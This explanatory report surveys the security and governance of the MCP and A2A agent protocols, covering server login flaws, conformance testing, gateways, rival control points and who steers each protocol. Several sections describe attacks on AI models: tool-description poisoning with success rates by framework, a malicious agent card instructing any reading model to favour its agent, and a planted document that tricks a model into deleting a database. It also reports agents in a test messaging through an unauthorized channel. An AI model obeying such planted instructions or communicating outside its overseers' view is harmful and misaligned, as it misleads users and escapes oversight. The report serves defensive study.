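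An open server doesn't break any rule, because MCP makes login optional. The 40.55 per cent reported by Zhou and colleagues is therefore the share of servers that the login rules don't apply to, not the share that violate them. Zhou and colleagues also examined a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. The population of servers changes quickly. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6 per cent had disappeared three days later.

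### Logins that work only for honest clients

Servers that do have a login often implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. The most common flaw was in registration, the step in which a client identifies itself to a login service and provides the address where login codes should be sent. On 114 of the servers, anyone could register any address, so an attacker could have a victim's code sent to the attacker's machine.

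The second most common flaw was failing to enforce PKCE, a protection for login codes that services must offer to work with MCP clients. Of the 119 servers, 81 accepted logins that omitted PKCE or used a weaker form of it. Honest clients always use PKCE, so ordinary logins succeed and the server's owner has no reason to suspect a problem. Zhou and colleagues think that many developers built only what clients need to connect and left out checks that matter only during an attack.

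The finding that every server had a flaw applies to these 119 and can't be extended to all servers with OAuth. The researchers started with 2,428 servers and kept the 1,118 that let clients register automatically, the feature behind the most common flaw. They then dropped duplicates, servers that didn't work and 316 with strict company access controls, which were probably among the best defended. The total number of flaws is also slightly uncertain, since the researchers report 325 but their counts by type add up to 335.

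It is harder to say how common other flaws are. Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities among the 414 tested servers, including tools that let a caller tamper with database queries, but a single server can have several, so fewer than 68 servers may be affected. Kraishan's scanner flagged a serious weakness in 11.1 per cent of servers, which Kraishan lowers to about 7.6 per cent after correcting for false alarms. Some types of alarm were mostly false. For example, only 7 of the 42 reported cases in which a caller could run commands on the server were real.

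### Which version servers follow

There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many servers follow each revision of MCP, although the revision determines which rules apply. Kraishan provides indirect evidence, finding that 308 of the 14,353 servers with available code declared a connection method that MCP has deprecated. The scanner flagged a serious weakness in 44.2 per cent of those 308, compared with 12.3 per cent of servers that used the replacement. Sohail recorded the version each open server agreed to use, but the paper's compliance score gives credit for any version since the first, released in November 2024, so every server gets that credit.

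Future surveys will also need new methods. Zhou and colleagues identified servers by their response to the handshake, which the July 2026 revision removed. Repeating their scan would miss any server that supports only the new revision.

Servers can also change while the protocol version stays the same. Kraishan compared successive registry entries for the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Of these, 370 had kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Most were probably routine moves, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't store tool descriptions, so it doesn't show when they change.

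### The claim that MCP has no security requirements

Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, traces weaknesses like these to the MCP specification, which he says "does not define normative security requirements". Normative requirements are those the specification marks with MUST. Syed's document is an Internet-Draft from June 2026. Individuals can submit such drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which tells readers in a standard notice to treat them only as work in progress.

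Taken literally, the claim is wrong. The ban on accepting tokens issued for other servers, for example, dates from June 2025. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) gives two more examples from the July 2026 revision. One requires protecting the `requestState` string against harmful tampering. The other requires the server to make sure that nobody uses the string twice when an operation may happen only once, such as the sale of a nonrefundable ticket.

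A weaker version of the claim has more support. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, sorted the 275 clauses in MCP's mid-2025 revision by how binding they are:

| Type of clause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MUST, for every program | 59 | 21.5% |
| MUST, in certain circumstances | 78 | 28.4% |
| Recommendation or permission | 138 | 50.2% |

The login rules belong in the middle row because an owner can avoid them all by not having a login. Sohail and Yang et al. both describe OAuth as compulsory for remote servers under the 2025 rules, but Padilla calls it optional, which matches MCP's current text.

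Login rules also couldn't prevent most of the six kinds of weakness Syed lists. For example, a tool can be tricked into fetching data from a company's internal network, or an error message can reveal too much about the server. Both problems arise in the server's code after the server has accepted a valid call, so Syed writes for the people who build and run servers.

One remedy in Syed's draft is already out of date. It would forbid servers from processing a tool call before the handshake is complete. Since July, valid requests arrive without a handshake, so a server that followed this rule would refuse them.

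### What passing a conformance test shows

Many developers rely on a library to implement the protocol's rules. Yang and colleagues used program analysis and an AI model to compare MCP's ten official libraries with the specification, and flagged 1,270 cases in which a library seemed to omit a clause. They estimate that about 14 per cent are false alarms. Many of the rest concern recommendations, which a library may ignore. For example, MCP recommends that a server notify its clients when its tools change, but the Python library didn't do this. As a result, a client may pass a new and hostile tool description to its model without warning anyone.

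Yang and colleagues rated 1,265 of the 1,270 cases as exploitable, so the rating hardly separates dangerous omissions from harmless ones. The response from maintainers is more informative. They acknowledged 20 of the 26 reports the researchers submitted and gave 5 high priority.

Conformance tests are supposed to catch such gaps. MCP has an official suite, which takes a client or server through a series of exchanges and checks its behavior. The company Yaw Labs publishes another suite for servers. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran both suites on servers built with the official Python and TypeScript libraries, then compared the specification's rules with the checks in each library's code. Where a check seemed to be missing, they tried a message or action that broke the rule to see whether the library would accept it. They tested against the November 2025 revision and finished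 in July 2026, before the new revision came out.

| Test | Python library | TypeScript library |
|---|---|---|
| Official suite | passed all 42 checks | passed all 42 checks |
| Yaw Labs suite | passed all 19 required checks | passed all 20 required checks |
| Gaps that Sun and colleagues confirmed | 13 | 19 |

Neither suite exposed any of these gaps, mainly because both send mostly valid messages. Passing shows that a program can communicate correctly with another program that follows the rules. To check whether it enforces a rule, a tester has to break the rule and see whether the program refuses. The suites could add such tests, and MCP's maintainers have invited Yang and colleagues to contribute their tool to the conformance work.

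Most of the gaps look minor. Twenty-one of the 32 concern the format of a value, such as when a library accepts any text where the specification requires a web address. Five concern behavior, including a mandatory authorization rule that the TypeScript library doesn't enforce. Sun and colleagues are withholding the details until the developers fix the problems.

They also tested whether the gaps reach deployed programs by sending malformed web addresses to 32 public servers from Google, Microsoft, Adobe and others. All 32 accepted the addresses in two fields that only describe the sender. When the malformed address instead named something to fetch, 15 of the 21 servers that offered fetching rejected it, 5 searched and found nothing, and 1 accepted it. Application developers had apparently added their own check where a bad address would cause trouble, much as the end-to-end argument recommends.

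### Public A2A agents

There is much less evidence for A2A. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) appears to be the only survey of deployed agents. It requested an agent card from 36.1 million domains and received 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. The survey accepted only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires, so it may have excluded cards in older formats. Such a scan also can't detect agents that run inside a company's network. Most other research, such as *A2ABreak* (2026), analyzes the protocol's design. Login and card signatures are optional in A2A, and it is still unclear how many agents use them.

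Two reviewers read all 310 cards and classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. They judged only the text, so a card that passed could still belong to an agent that misbehaves. The researchers then gave nine AI models the same task. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged 45.7 per cent of the benign ones.

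### Whether models obey poisoned descriptions

A poisoned tool description can follow every formatting rule, so the harm it does depends largely on the model that reads it. MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark, was an early large test of this. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), the benchmark contains 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real MCP servers and 353 real tools. The 20 agent setups tested generally failed, and more capable models were often easier to exploit, perhaps because they follow instructions more reliably.

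Newer models still fall for such attacks. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) covers 18 models in 12 frameworks, the software packages that developers use to build agents. The tests ran from 22 to 24 July 2026, with up to 810 trials per framework. Results for six of the frameworks were:

| Framework | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| LlamaIndex | 24.1% |
| Semantic Kernel | 23.7% |
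| Google ADK | 23.4% |
| Haystack | 23.4% |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% |
| AG2 | 4.6% |

All models received the same prompts and tool definitions, so AG2's low figure suggests that the software around a model can affect results. AG2 may be an exception, though, since *Weighing the Envelope* cites another study in which the framework explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in results.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two generations of models, although it tests WebMCP, a related scheme in which web pages offer tools to agents. The older models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newer ones were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two attacks that needed only the presence of a hostile tool worked almost every time on both generations. Five others, which relied on the wording of a tool's description, had an average success rate of 39 per cent against the older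 models and 30 per cent against the newer ones. Three of these five never worked against Claude Opus 4.6, but another worked in half of the trials. Better models therefore seem to help against deceptive wording, but hardly at all against attacks that don't depend on it. Neither study covers the models released since August.

Actual poisoning may still be rare. Kraishan's scanner found no cases in the 14,353 servers whose code it searched, but it could have missed some, because it recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 code repositories and would not detect disguised instructions. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study that reported poisoning in 5.5 per cent of 1,899 servers. The two studies probably differ in what they count as poisoning.

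### Harm without an invalid message

While examining open servers, Zhou and colleagues found one that a company used to manage its customer relations. The company had intended it for internal use but mistakenly put it online without a login. Anyone who connected could use ordinary tool calls to query more than 5,000 records, which included customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. The fault was in the deployment rather than the model or the library, and the specification allowed servers without a login. Making logins compulsory in the specification might not have helped, because the company had forgotten the login rather than decided against it. The company would have discovered the mistake only if the library had blocked the server from starting or clients had rejected the connection.

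The malicious card in the A2A survey is a milder case. It advertises an agent for cryptocurrency analysis, and its sales text includes an instruction for any model that reads it to recommend that agent above others. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found that the card had every compulsory field, and the specification has no rule that would exclude it. Any harm would require a model that follows the instruction and a company that lets the model choose suppliers unchecked. It is unknown whether this has happened.

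*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), whose case studies include a data leak involving Supabase, describes a type of failure that starts with the model. An attacker plants a document in a company's knowledge base that misleads the model into treating the deletion of a database as authorized. The model's call would be well formed, and the server would have no reason to refuse it if the agent's account had permission. The model makes the mistake, but the deployment is also at fault if it lets a model delete a database without a person's approval.

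## Whether the protocol is the only common control point

A shared protocol is the only common control point in an agent ecosystem if it is a control point, is common to every interaction, and has no rivals. MCP forbids servers to accept tokens issued for other servers, and a server that follows this rule refuses a purchase attempted with such a token, so the protocol is a control point for at least some rules. Whether it is common to every interaction depends on how much agents do without it, and whether it has rivals depends on who else can stop an agent's action.

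### Eight places to set a rule

Suppose a journalist discovers that the ticketing firm's `book_ticket` tool sells travelers' plans to an advertiser. MCP's stewards could not stop people from using it, because the specification sets rules for all tools and has no way to exclude one. They could forbid the resale of data, but no MCP message would reveal a breach. But that same day, the rail agency could disconnect the tool or block it at a gateway, a registry could delete its entry, and the company that hosts the ticketing firm's server could shut it down.

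The table compares the protocol with seven rivals. It describes their reach in words rather than numbers because the share of interactions each one covers depends on how a company sets up its agents.

| Control point | What passes through it | Who can change its rules | How fast a change takes effect | Can it refuse an act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocol | all MCP and A2A messages, nothing else | its stewards | months or years | no, a program has to |
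| Host application | nearly everything its own agent does | its developer and operator | with a new setting or update | yes |
| Model provider | every step for which an agent uses its models | the provider | at once, unless a contract requires notice | yes, by withholding the model |
| Gateway | traffic that a company routes through it | that company | with a new setting | yes |
| Registry or app directory | searches for tools and agents | its owner | at once for new users | no, only a listing |
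| Company login system | logins with that company's accounts | the company | at once for new tokens, at expiry for many old ones | yes, if the tool needs such a login |
| Cloud platform | programs that run on it | its owner | at once, unless a contract requires notice | yes, at least by stopping a program |
| Phone operating system | what agents and apps do through the system | its developer | with a new review rule or update | yes, on its own phones |

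The protocol is weakest as a control point when a change must take effect quickly or when operators refuse to adopt it. If MCP's maintainers deprecate a feature in the next revision, their twelve-month rule prevents its removal until at least the end of March 2028. Operators can keep an old version running for longer by not updating. The protocol's advantage is that it reaches across firms. In the example of the trip to Cologne, each agency's host covers one agent and each company's login system covers its own accounts, but all five firms use the same message formats.

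Model providers come closest to matching that reach. If the company's agent and both agencies' agents ran on the same model, its provider would process the 200-euro limit and both prices. But they would arrive in separate requests from three customers, and the provider couldn't tell that they belonged to one trip unless the firms also sent a shared identifier. The provider could still apply a general rule, for example by training the model to ask before every nonrefundable purchase. That rule would cover all three agents without any change to MCP or A2A, but it would not cover an agent running on a rival's model.

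Registries alone are a weak control point. Deleting the `book_ticket` entry would keep new customers from finding the tool there, but the rail agent already has its address and could keep buying tickets. A listing also does little to tie a name to a particular host, since Kraishan found servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. A registry's owner has more control when it also hosts the servers, as Smithery does, because it can then require a login to use them.

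A company's login system gives it strong control over access within the company. The MCP extension Enterprise-Managed Authorization is meant to let a company decide centrally which servers its employees' applications may reach. The employee's company could use it to block her access to a risky tool. But the company's system doesn't control access when the rail agency's agent logs in at the ticketing firm, because neither account belongs to the company.

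A cloud platform can combine several of these powers. Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon all let customers run agents that use A2A on their platforms, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Microsoft's Foundry also offers a single MCP address for many tools. In the Model Context Protocol's July release post, a Microsoft vice president describes this as "centralizing governance, identity, and observability". For a company that keeps its agents and tools in Foundry, Microsoft's settings probably matter more from day to day than the MCP specification, but those settings don't control other companies' agents on other clouds.

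### How a gateway handles a tool call

A gateway can inspect individual calls, which a registry can't do, and a company can usually add one without rewriting its agents. Microsoft's draft for an MCP gateway, which predates the July 2026 revision, gives the procedure in detail. Suppose the rail agency puts such a gateway between its agent and all outside tools. When the agent calls `book_ticket`, the gateway makes four checks in order:

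1. If the tool is on a deny list, the gateway refuses the call.
2. If the agency has written an allow list and the tool is not on it, the gateway refuses the call.
3. If the tool is on a list of sensitive tools, the gateway asks an approval function, which receives the agent's identity, the tool's name and the arguments.
4. If the agent has used up its allowance of calls, the gateway refuses the call.

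The gateway then forwards the call and scans the reply for passwords, personal data, wording typical of prompt injection, and web addresses that seem to carry data out. Depending on the agency's settings, it blocks a suspicious reply, removes the suspicious text, or only records it.

An empty allow list permits every tool, although the draft's principles give unknown agents no tool access until someone grants it. A company that installs the gateway without writing any lists therefore gets scanning and logs, but no restriction on which tools its agents can call. If a manager hasn't yet answered an approval request, the gateway blocks the call instead of holding it, so the agent has to try again later. The allowance limits how many calls an agent makes, not how much it spends, so two calls could buy two 900-euro tickets.

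The approval function could do better because it receives `max_price_eur` and can compare it with a limit, but it would still cover only the rail agency's purchases. A gateway at the employee's company that handled both A2A and MCP could have detected that the full 200-euro limit went out twice, if it could interpret "no more than 200 euros" in a message written for an AI model.

The draft also has the gateway store a fingerprint of each tool's description and argument format, and raise an alert if either changes. This catches a tool that becomes malicious after approval but not one that was malicious from the start. Another check looks for imitations by comparing tool names across servers, and treats a name as an attack if changing one or two letters would turn it into the name of a tool on another server. An honest competitor that called its tool `book_tickets` would trigger this check.

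### What the headers add

Since July 2026, the routing headers have included the tool's name, so a gateway can check `book_ticket` against its lists without reading the body of the request. A company can therefore use ordinary web equipment for this check. The Model Context Protocol release post mentions rate limiters and web firewalls.

A gateway that reads only the headers relies on servers to reject any request whose headers and body disagree. Otherwise, according to Model Context Protocol's *StandardHeaderValidator*, a page about the official PHP library, a caller could "show a gateway one request and the server another". Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* explains why it is therefore safer to refuse a call based on its headers than to approve one. If the header names a forbidden tool, the gateway is right to refuse, because the body either names the same tool or names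 another, in which case the server would have rejected the request anyway. But if the header names the harmless `search_trains`, the gateway depends on the server to detect a body that names `book_ticket`. That server may belong to another firm, and the surveys of deployed servers give little reason to assume that they all check. Tigera, which sells network security software, therefore advises that gateways keep reading the body before approving sensitive operations.

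The other reason to read the body is to check the arguments, but MCP now partly removes that need. A server's owner can mark an argument so that clients copy it into a header. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, a database tool marks its `region` argument, and a query for the western United States carries the header `Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1`. If the ticketing firm marked `max_price_eur`, the rail agency's gateway could refuse any request with a price limit above €200 without opening the body.

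The details also limit this. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the headers allows whole numbers but not the general number type, so a price with a fraction would have to be in cents. Only the ticketing firm can add the mark, so the rail agency depends on its supplier for a check on the agency's own spending. The header would also give the most the agent is willing to pay, while the price the firm actually charges comes back in the body of the reply.

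A gateway also misses traffic that doesn't pass through it. Messages between a host and an MCP server on the same machine usually travel over standard input and output, so a gateway has no HTTP headers or network connection to inspect. Clients on such connections may ignore the marks on arguments. A company can route its remote traffic through agentgateway, an open-source gateway that the Agentic AI Foundation hosts alongside both protocols, and still not know about a tool that an employee has installed on a laptop.

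July's headers show that a protocol can strengthen rival control points, such as gateways. Because every client sends the tool's name in the same place, a company can write one gateway rule for tools from hundreds of suppliers, even though the headers themselves don't block calls. Without that common placement, a gateway would need to understand each supplier's format, as gateways for ordinary APIs often do.

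### Huawei's open protocol and closed gate

On phones running Huawei's HarmonyOS operating system, A2A links the assistant Celia to the agents inside apps, so an open protocol operates inside a platform that one company controls. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Celia can hand a long task to an app's agent, operate the app's screens through that agent, or ask it for recommendations that fit what the user is doing. Lawfare describes Huawei's recent HarmonyOS updates as an attempt to connect parts of China's AI ecosystem that had been walled off from each other.

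Anyone may write an A2A agent without asking Huawei, but Huawei decides which agents Celia will call, and so which ones can reach Celia's users. According to Huawei's *Intelligent Agent*, a guide for developers, a company that wants to build agents on the Celia platform must email Huawei with a reason and wait to be whitelisted. It needs separate permission for agents that choose their own tools. Before release, it can test an agent on real phones with up to 100 groups of 100 users. Huawei then reviews the agent and can reject it. The guide covers agents built with Huawei's own tools, so an app firm that runs its agent elsewhere and connects it over A2A may face a different procedure.

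Because Huawei has adopted A2A, app developers don't have to support a private format, but Huawei still decides which of them to admit. Other phone makers are moving the same way. According to 黄's Chinese business report *微信给AI手机留了一道门*, Vivo adopted A2A in 2025 and distributes agents through its own channels, and Oppo prefers A2A for popular apps.

Huawei's power doesn't extend to apps its users can't do without. WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, has 1.4 billion users, according to Yicai's *Tencent Is Working to Let Phone AI Assistants Trigger WeChat Calls, Messages*. WeChat lets phone assistants send messages and start voice or video calls, but only if both the user and WeChat consent. The assistant passes on the instruction, and WeChat's agent carries it out and returns the result. Cheng, in *WeChat opens the door to phone-based AI agents, on its own terms*, notes that people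 can change phones more easily than give up WeChat, so phone makers have to wait for Tencent's approval.

*发微信不用再点开了* (韦 and 张, 2026), a Beijing News report, quotes a telecoms analyst asking who has the final say in the arrangement between Huawei and Tencent. Huawei can drop WeChat from the agents that Celia uses, and Tencent can refuse any action inside WeChat, but A2A's stewards can do neither.

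It is also unclear how closely the WeChat link follows the public specification. The Agentic AI Foundation says the link runs over A2A, while Cheng writes more loosely of "agent-to-agent (A2A) capabilities" and an encrypted, controlled protocol. The analyst in the Beijing News warned that the scheme would be hard to extend if each pair of companies made its own arrangements without a uniform standard. Huawei's own engineers see technical reasons to go beyond the standard. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration Context and AuthZ*, a talk for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Li and Shao argued that A2A and MCP work poorly on phones because agents repeatedly exchange context as plain text, which wastes limited computing power and makes tasks fail. If phone makers fix this with private additions, the shared format will cover less of what their agents do.

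### OpenAI and Cursor

Model providers have a different power, because they can withhold their models. This became visible in a 2026 dispute over Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, including OpenAI. On 14 August, Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for 60 billion dollars. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, proposed 12 November as the final day, and said Cursor would get no future models.

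OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought it, and said Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner and allowed at most 76 days' notice.

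MCP and A2A specify how an agent requests a service, but they don't require a provider to supply it. If a model provider had cut off Cursor, Cursor could have followed both specifications and its connections to outside tools could have kept working, but its agents would have needed another company's model to choose those tools.

The cutoff never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November without naming a new end date. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new agreement that the two companies announced on 2 December. By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including the advanced model Astra, and the agreement has stronger protections around the use of the models and their outputs.

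OpenAI may have used its notice to win those protections, but outsiders can't tell how much they are worth. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), and OpenAI has published few details of the protections. Commercial motives may explain the reversal just as well. Clubic relays speculation by TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to gain OpenAI as a data center customer.

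The case also shows the limits of a provider's control. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of the tool's user traffic. Truell had reason to play down the loss, but if the figure is roughly right, 95 per cent of the traffic would have continued as before. Users could also have reached OpenAI's models through other clouds or with their own access keys. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that a user's own key would have worked for chat and ordinary agent requests, but not for autocomplete, automations or background agents. The threat was therefore most serious for long-running background agents, which act with the least supervision.

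Withdrawing a model is also a crude way to govern agents. It stops every act that depends on the model, good or bad. If a provider withdraws the model from a tool because it fears what the tool's owner might do, the developers who use the tool lose the model too.

### Acts that use neither protocol

The rail agent can buy a ticket without MCP. It can fill in the form on the ticketing firm's website, run the firm's command-line program if there is one, or send a request directly to the firm's API. Many firms had APIs long before MCP existed. The purchase is the same in each case, but MCP's rules don't apply to it, and a gateway that reads only MCP headers won't detect it.

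Agents also depend on a kind of traffic that neither protocol covers, namely the requests that a host sends to its model. Suppose an agent on a remote model makes n tool calls over MCP, one at a time. The host asks the model what to do, makes the first call, and returns the result to the model, which then decides on the next step. By the end, the host has made n tool calls and n + 1 requests to the model provider, usually through the provider's own interface. MCP's share of the exchanges is therefore

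n / (2n + 1),

which is a third for a single call and just under 48 per cent for ten. The share is higher when a model asks for several tools in one step, and lower when the agent also uses tools built into its host. The end of sampling will add to the traffic outside, because servers that relied on it will have to call a model provider directly.

This count treats a model request the same as a purchase, though only the purchase changes anything outside the agent. The share of agents' purchases, messages and changes to data that goes through MCP or A2A would be more useful. The download totals from MCP's maintainers don't measure this share, and neither does Honeycomb's figure for queries made by agents, which compares agents with people rather than MCP with other routes.

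Events on Chinese phones show that agent traffic can move between routes. Until recently, phone assistants operated WeChat by reading the screen and imitating taps. Cheng explains that to send a small gift of money, an assistant would unlock the phone, open WeChat, find the contact, enter the amount and trigger the payment. WeChat blocked this. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE previewed an assistant that could operate many apps this way, and users soon reported that WeChat was logging them out. The shopping site Taobao, the payment service Alipay and two large banks also imposed restrictions.

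WeChat then opened its A2A route, initially for calls and messages. An A2A rule about calls and messages now has more effect than it would have had in 2024, but only because Tencent closed the alternative. Few firms can do the same. The ticketing firm sells to people through its website, and a program that fills in the form looks much like a customer. If the firm blocks visitors who behave like programs, it will lose some customers and still let the more careful agents through.

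Agents may also communicate through channels that no firm has offered them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI test had exchanged messages through an unauthorized channel. A2A's rules could not have applied to those messages, but the operator of the machines could at least have cut the connection.

Agents don't do everything through MCP and A2A, and a strict rule could push more of their activity elsewhere. If MCP required a purchase approval that the ticketing firm's website didn't require, an operator in a hurry could send its agent to the website. The rule would work only if the firm required the same approval on every route, which would make it the firm's rule as much as MCP's. The protocols' advantage is greatest when two programs from different firms have to hand over work without any earlier arrangement. A browser lets the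 rail agent buy a ticket, but it gives the company's agent no standard way to delegate the journey, follow its progress and answer a question halfway through.

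## Whether the protocols' stewards act as integrators

No firm has to use MCP or A2A, but firms that use them follow rules set by the protocols' stewards, a small group they probably didn't choose. An integrator would also set rules for the five firms in the trip to Cologne, and would have several other duties. The table compares the two jobs, using MCP's stewards as the example.

| Integrator's function | In the trip to Cologne | What MCP's stewards do |
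|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | keep the whole trip under 200 euros | set rules for messages, but none for a trip |
| Choosing components | pick the agencies and booking tools | pick technical standards and official extensions |
| Controlling versions | move every program to a new version together | publish revisions and retire features, but can't update anyone's program |
| Testing the whole | run trial bookings through all five firms | run a conformance suite for clients and servers |
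| Answering for failure | make good the 15 euros | correct the specification |

The stewards do choose some components. MCP's specification relies on OAuth for logins, JSON Schema for describing a tool's arguments, and W3C Trace Context for tracing. Choosing these standards and making them fit together is integration work, but it is limited to the specification. The stewards have no say in which ticketing firm the rail agency picks.

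The stewards also accept very little responsibility for failures. According to the Model Context Protocol governance page, new code and specification text normally carry the Apache License 2.0. That license provides the work "as is" and excludes most liability, so a company that lost money because of a flaw in the specification would probably have no claim against the people who wrote it. The stewards act most like an integrator when they control versions, and how much power that gives them depends on who makes the decisions.

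### Eight people and two vetoes

MCP's governance page sets out a hierarchy. Maintainers run particular areas, such as a library. Core Maintainers steer the specification, meet every two weeks to vote on proposals, and can overturn a Maintainer's decision by majority vote. Lead Maintainers are Core Maintainers who can also veto any decision by the others and appoint or remove Core Maintainers. The Model Context Protocol contributor ladder, which defines the roles, lets a Lead Maintainer use these powers alone and hold the position for life.

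| Member | Role | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Peter Alexander | Core Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Paul Carleton | Core Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Nick Cooper | Core Maintainer | OpenAI |
| Clare Liguori | Core Maintainer | Amazon Web Services (AWS) |
| Caitie McCaffrey | Core Maintainer | Microsoft |
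| Kurtis Van Gent | Core Maintainer | Google |

The Model Context Protocol post on the latest appointments gives the employers of Delimarsky and Liguori, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) gives those of Soria Parra, McCaffrey and Cooper. The employers of Alexander, Carleton and Van Gent come from their public profiles, which are less reliable. If the profiles are correct, four of the group's eight members work for Anthropic. Under a simple majority, those four could block a proposal but would need one more vote to pass it. The veto matters more, because both people who hold it work for the same company.

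Membership formally belongs to individuals, not companies, and has no term limit, so if Liguori left AWS, she would keep her role and AWS couldn't send a replacement. This stops a company from buying a vote, but the balance between employers can shift whenever a member changes jobs. Delimarsky, for instance, worked at Microsoft before joining Anthropic.

The project expects Lead Maintainers to explain their reasoning in public. They can't change the governance rules alone, because LF Projects, a company under the Linux Foundation, must also approve any change. Although the role is for life, a Lead Maintainer can leave, and MCP's other inventor, Justin Spahr-Summers, already has emeritus status. When one Lead Maintainer leaves, the remaining ones choose the successor. If none remain, the Core Maintainers choose one by majority vote within 30 days, and until then the project makes decisions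 by two-thirds vote. Soria Parra (2025) wrote and sponsored *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, which proposed the original succession rules.

Anyone may suggest a change to MCP, but formally submitting one has become harder. The project's original 2025 proposal process invited anyone to open an issue on GitHub and look for a sponsor among the maintainers. In November 2025, proposals moved to pull requests, which are suggested edits to the project's files. Only people with the rank of Member now open pull requests on the specification. Membership requires at least one accepted contribution, two to three months of activity, and sponsorship by either two people from different organizations or one Core or Lead Maintainer. The ticketing firm could still raise a problem in an issue, but it would seem to need a Member's help to submit a proposal.

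### What membership of the foundation buys

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025, the day the foundation was announced. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it as a directed fund, a pool of members' money for a set purpose, under the Linux Foundation. According to the Model Context Protocol post on the move, the foundation's governing board decides on budgets, investments, member recruitment and new projects. Each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction, and MCP's maintainers stayed in place.

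The Stack, a technology news site, reported the fees at launch:

| Tier | Fee | What the member gets |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | its own board seat and full votes on key policy decisions |
| Gold | $200,000 | the right to nominate someone for a shared board seat, and quarterly meetings with platinum members |

The first eight platinum members were Anthropic, AWS, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the listed price, they contributed $2.8 million in total. The foundation began with 18 gold members and added another 18 in February 2026, along with 79 members in a third tier, silver (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). If all 36 gold members paid the listed price, they contributed $7.2 million, more than twice as much as the platinum members, but they have to share seats.

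The board's chair, David Nalley, works for AWS. The members include direct rivals, as well as Akamai. Akamai joined as a gold member in February, and Akamai employees later publicly criticized the July revision. Axios reported that there were more than 250 members by August.

Membership fees don't buy a vote on the specification. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that "no single member can steer things unilaterally" and that project maintainers make technical decisions. The board could not order MCP's maintainers to add a budget field, but it could influence the protocols through money, for example by paying for better conformance tests or admitting a rival project.

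### A2A's committee

A2A has a technical steering committee of company representatives. When IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, Kate Blair of IBM joined the committee's representatives from Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow and SAP. A2A's leaders therefore come from more companies than MCP's, though all eight companies are large technology firms. To influence the protocol, a small hotel agency would have to persuade one of them or take part as a contributor.

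When the Agentic AI Foundation announced A2A's arrival on 17 August 2026, it did not describe any change to this committee. A2A already belonged to the Linux Foundation, so the move put it under a different budget and board but kept the same parent organization. The foundation's policy of leaving technical decisions to its projects suggests that the committee kept its powers.

MCP and A2A are now governed in the same place but in different ways, although the announcement also claims that the full stack of agent software is governed "in the same way and in the same place". One person at Anthropic can veto a change to MCP, while A2A relies on a committee with members from eight companies. The shared location doesn't give anyone authority over both protocols' technical content, so if the employee's budget gets lost where A2A hands over to MCP, two separate groups would have to agree on a remedy.

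### How sessions disappeared

The July 2026 revision shows what MCP's stewards can do when they agree. In December 2025, Van Gent and Shaun Smith, who maintained MCP's transport work, published a plan for changing how its messages travel. The main steps followed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 March | Alexander proposes removing sessions |
| 31 March and 1 April | maintainers meet and agree that MCP needs a deprecation policy |
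| 14 April | Van Gent proposes deprecating Sampling, Roots and Logging |
| 17 April | Delimarsky drafts the deprecation policy |
| 21 May | maintainers lock the release candidate |
| 28 July | the final revision appears |

Sessions were removed 139 days after their removal was proposed. Three core group members each wrote and sponsored a proposal. Hefner and Roth wrote a fourth, to remove the opening handshake, and Van Gent sponsored it.

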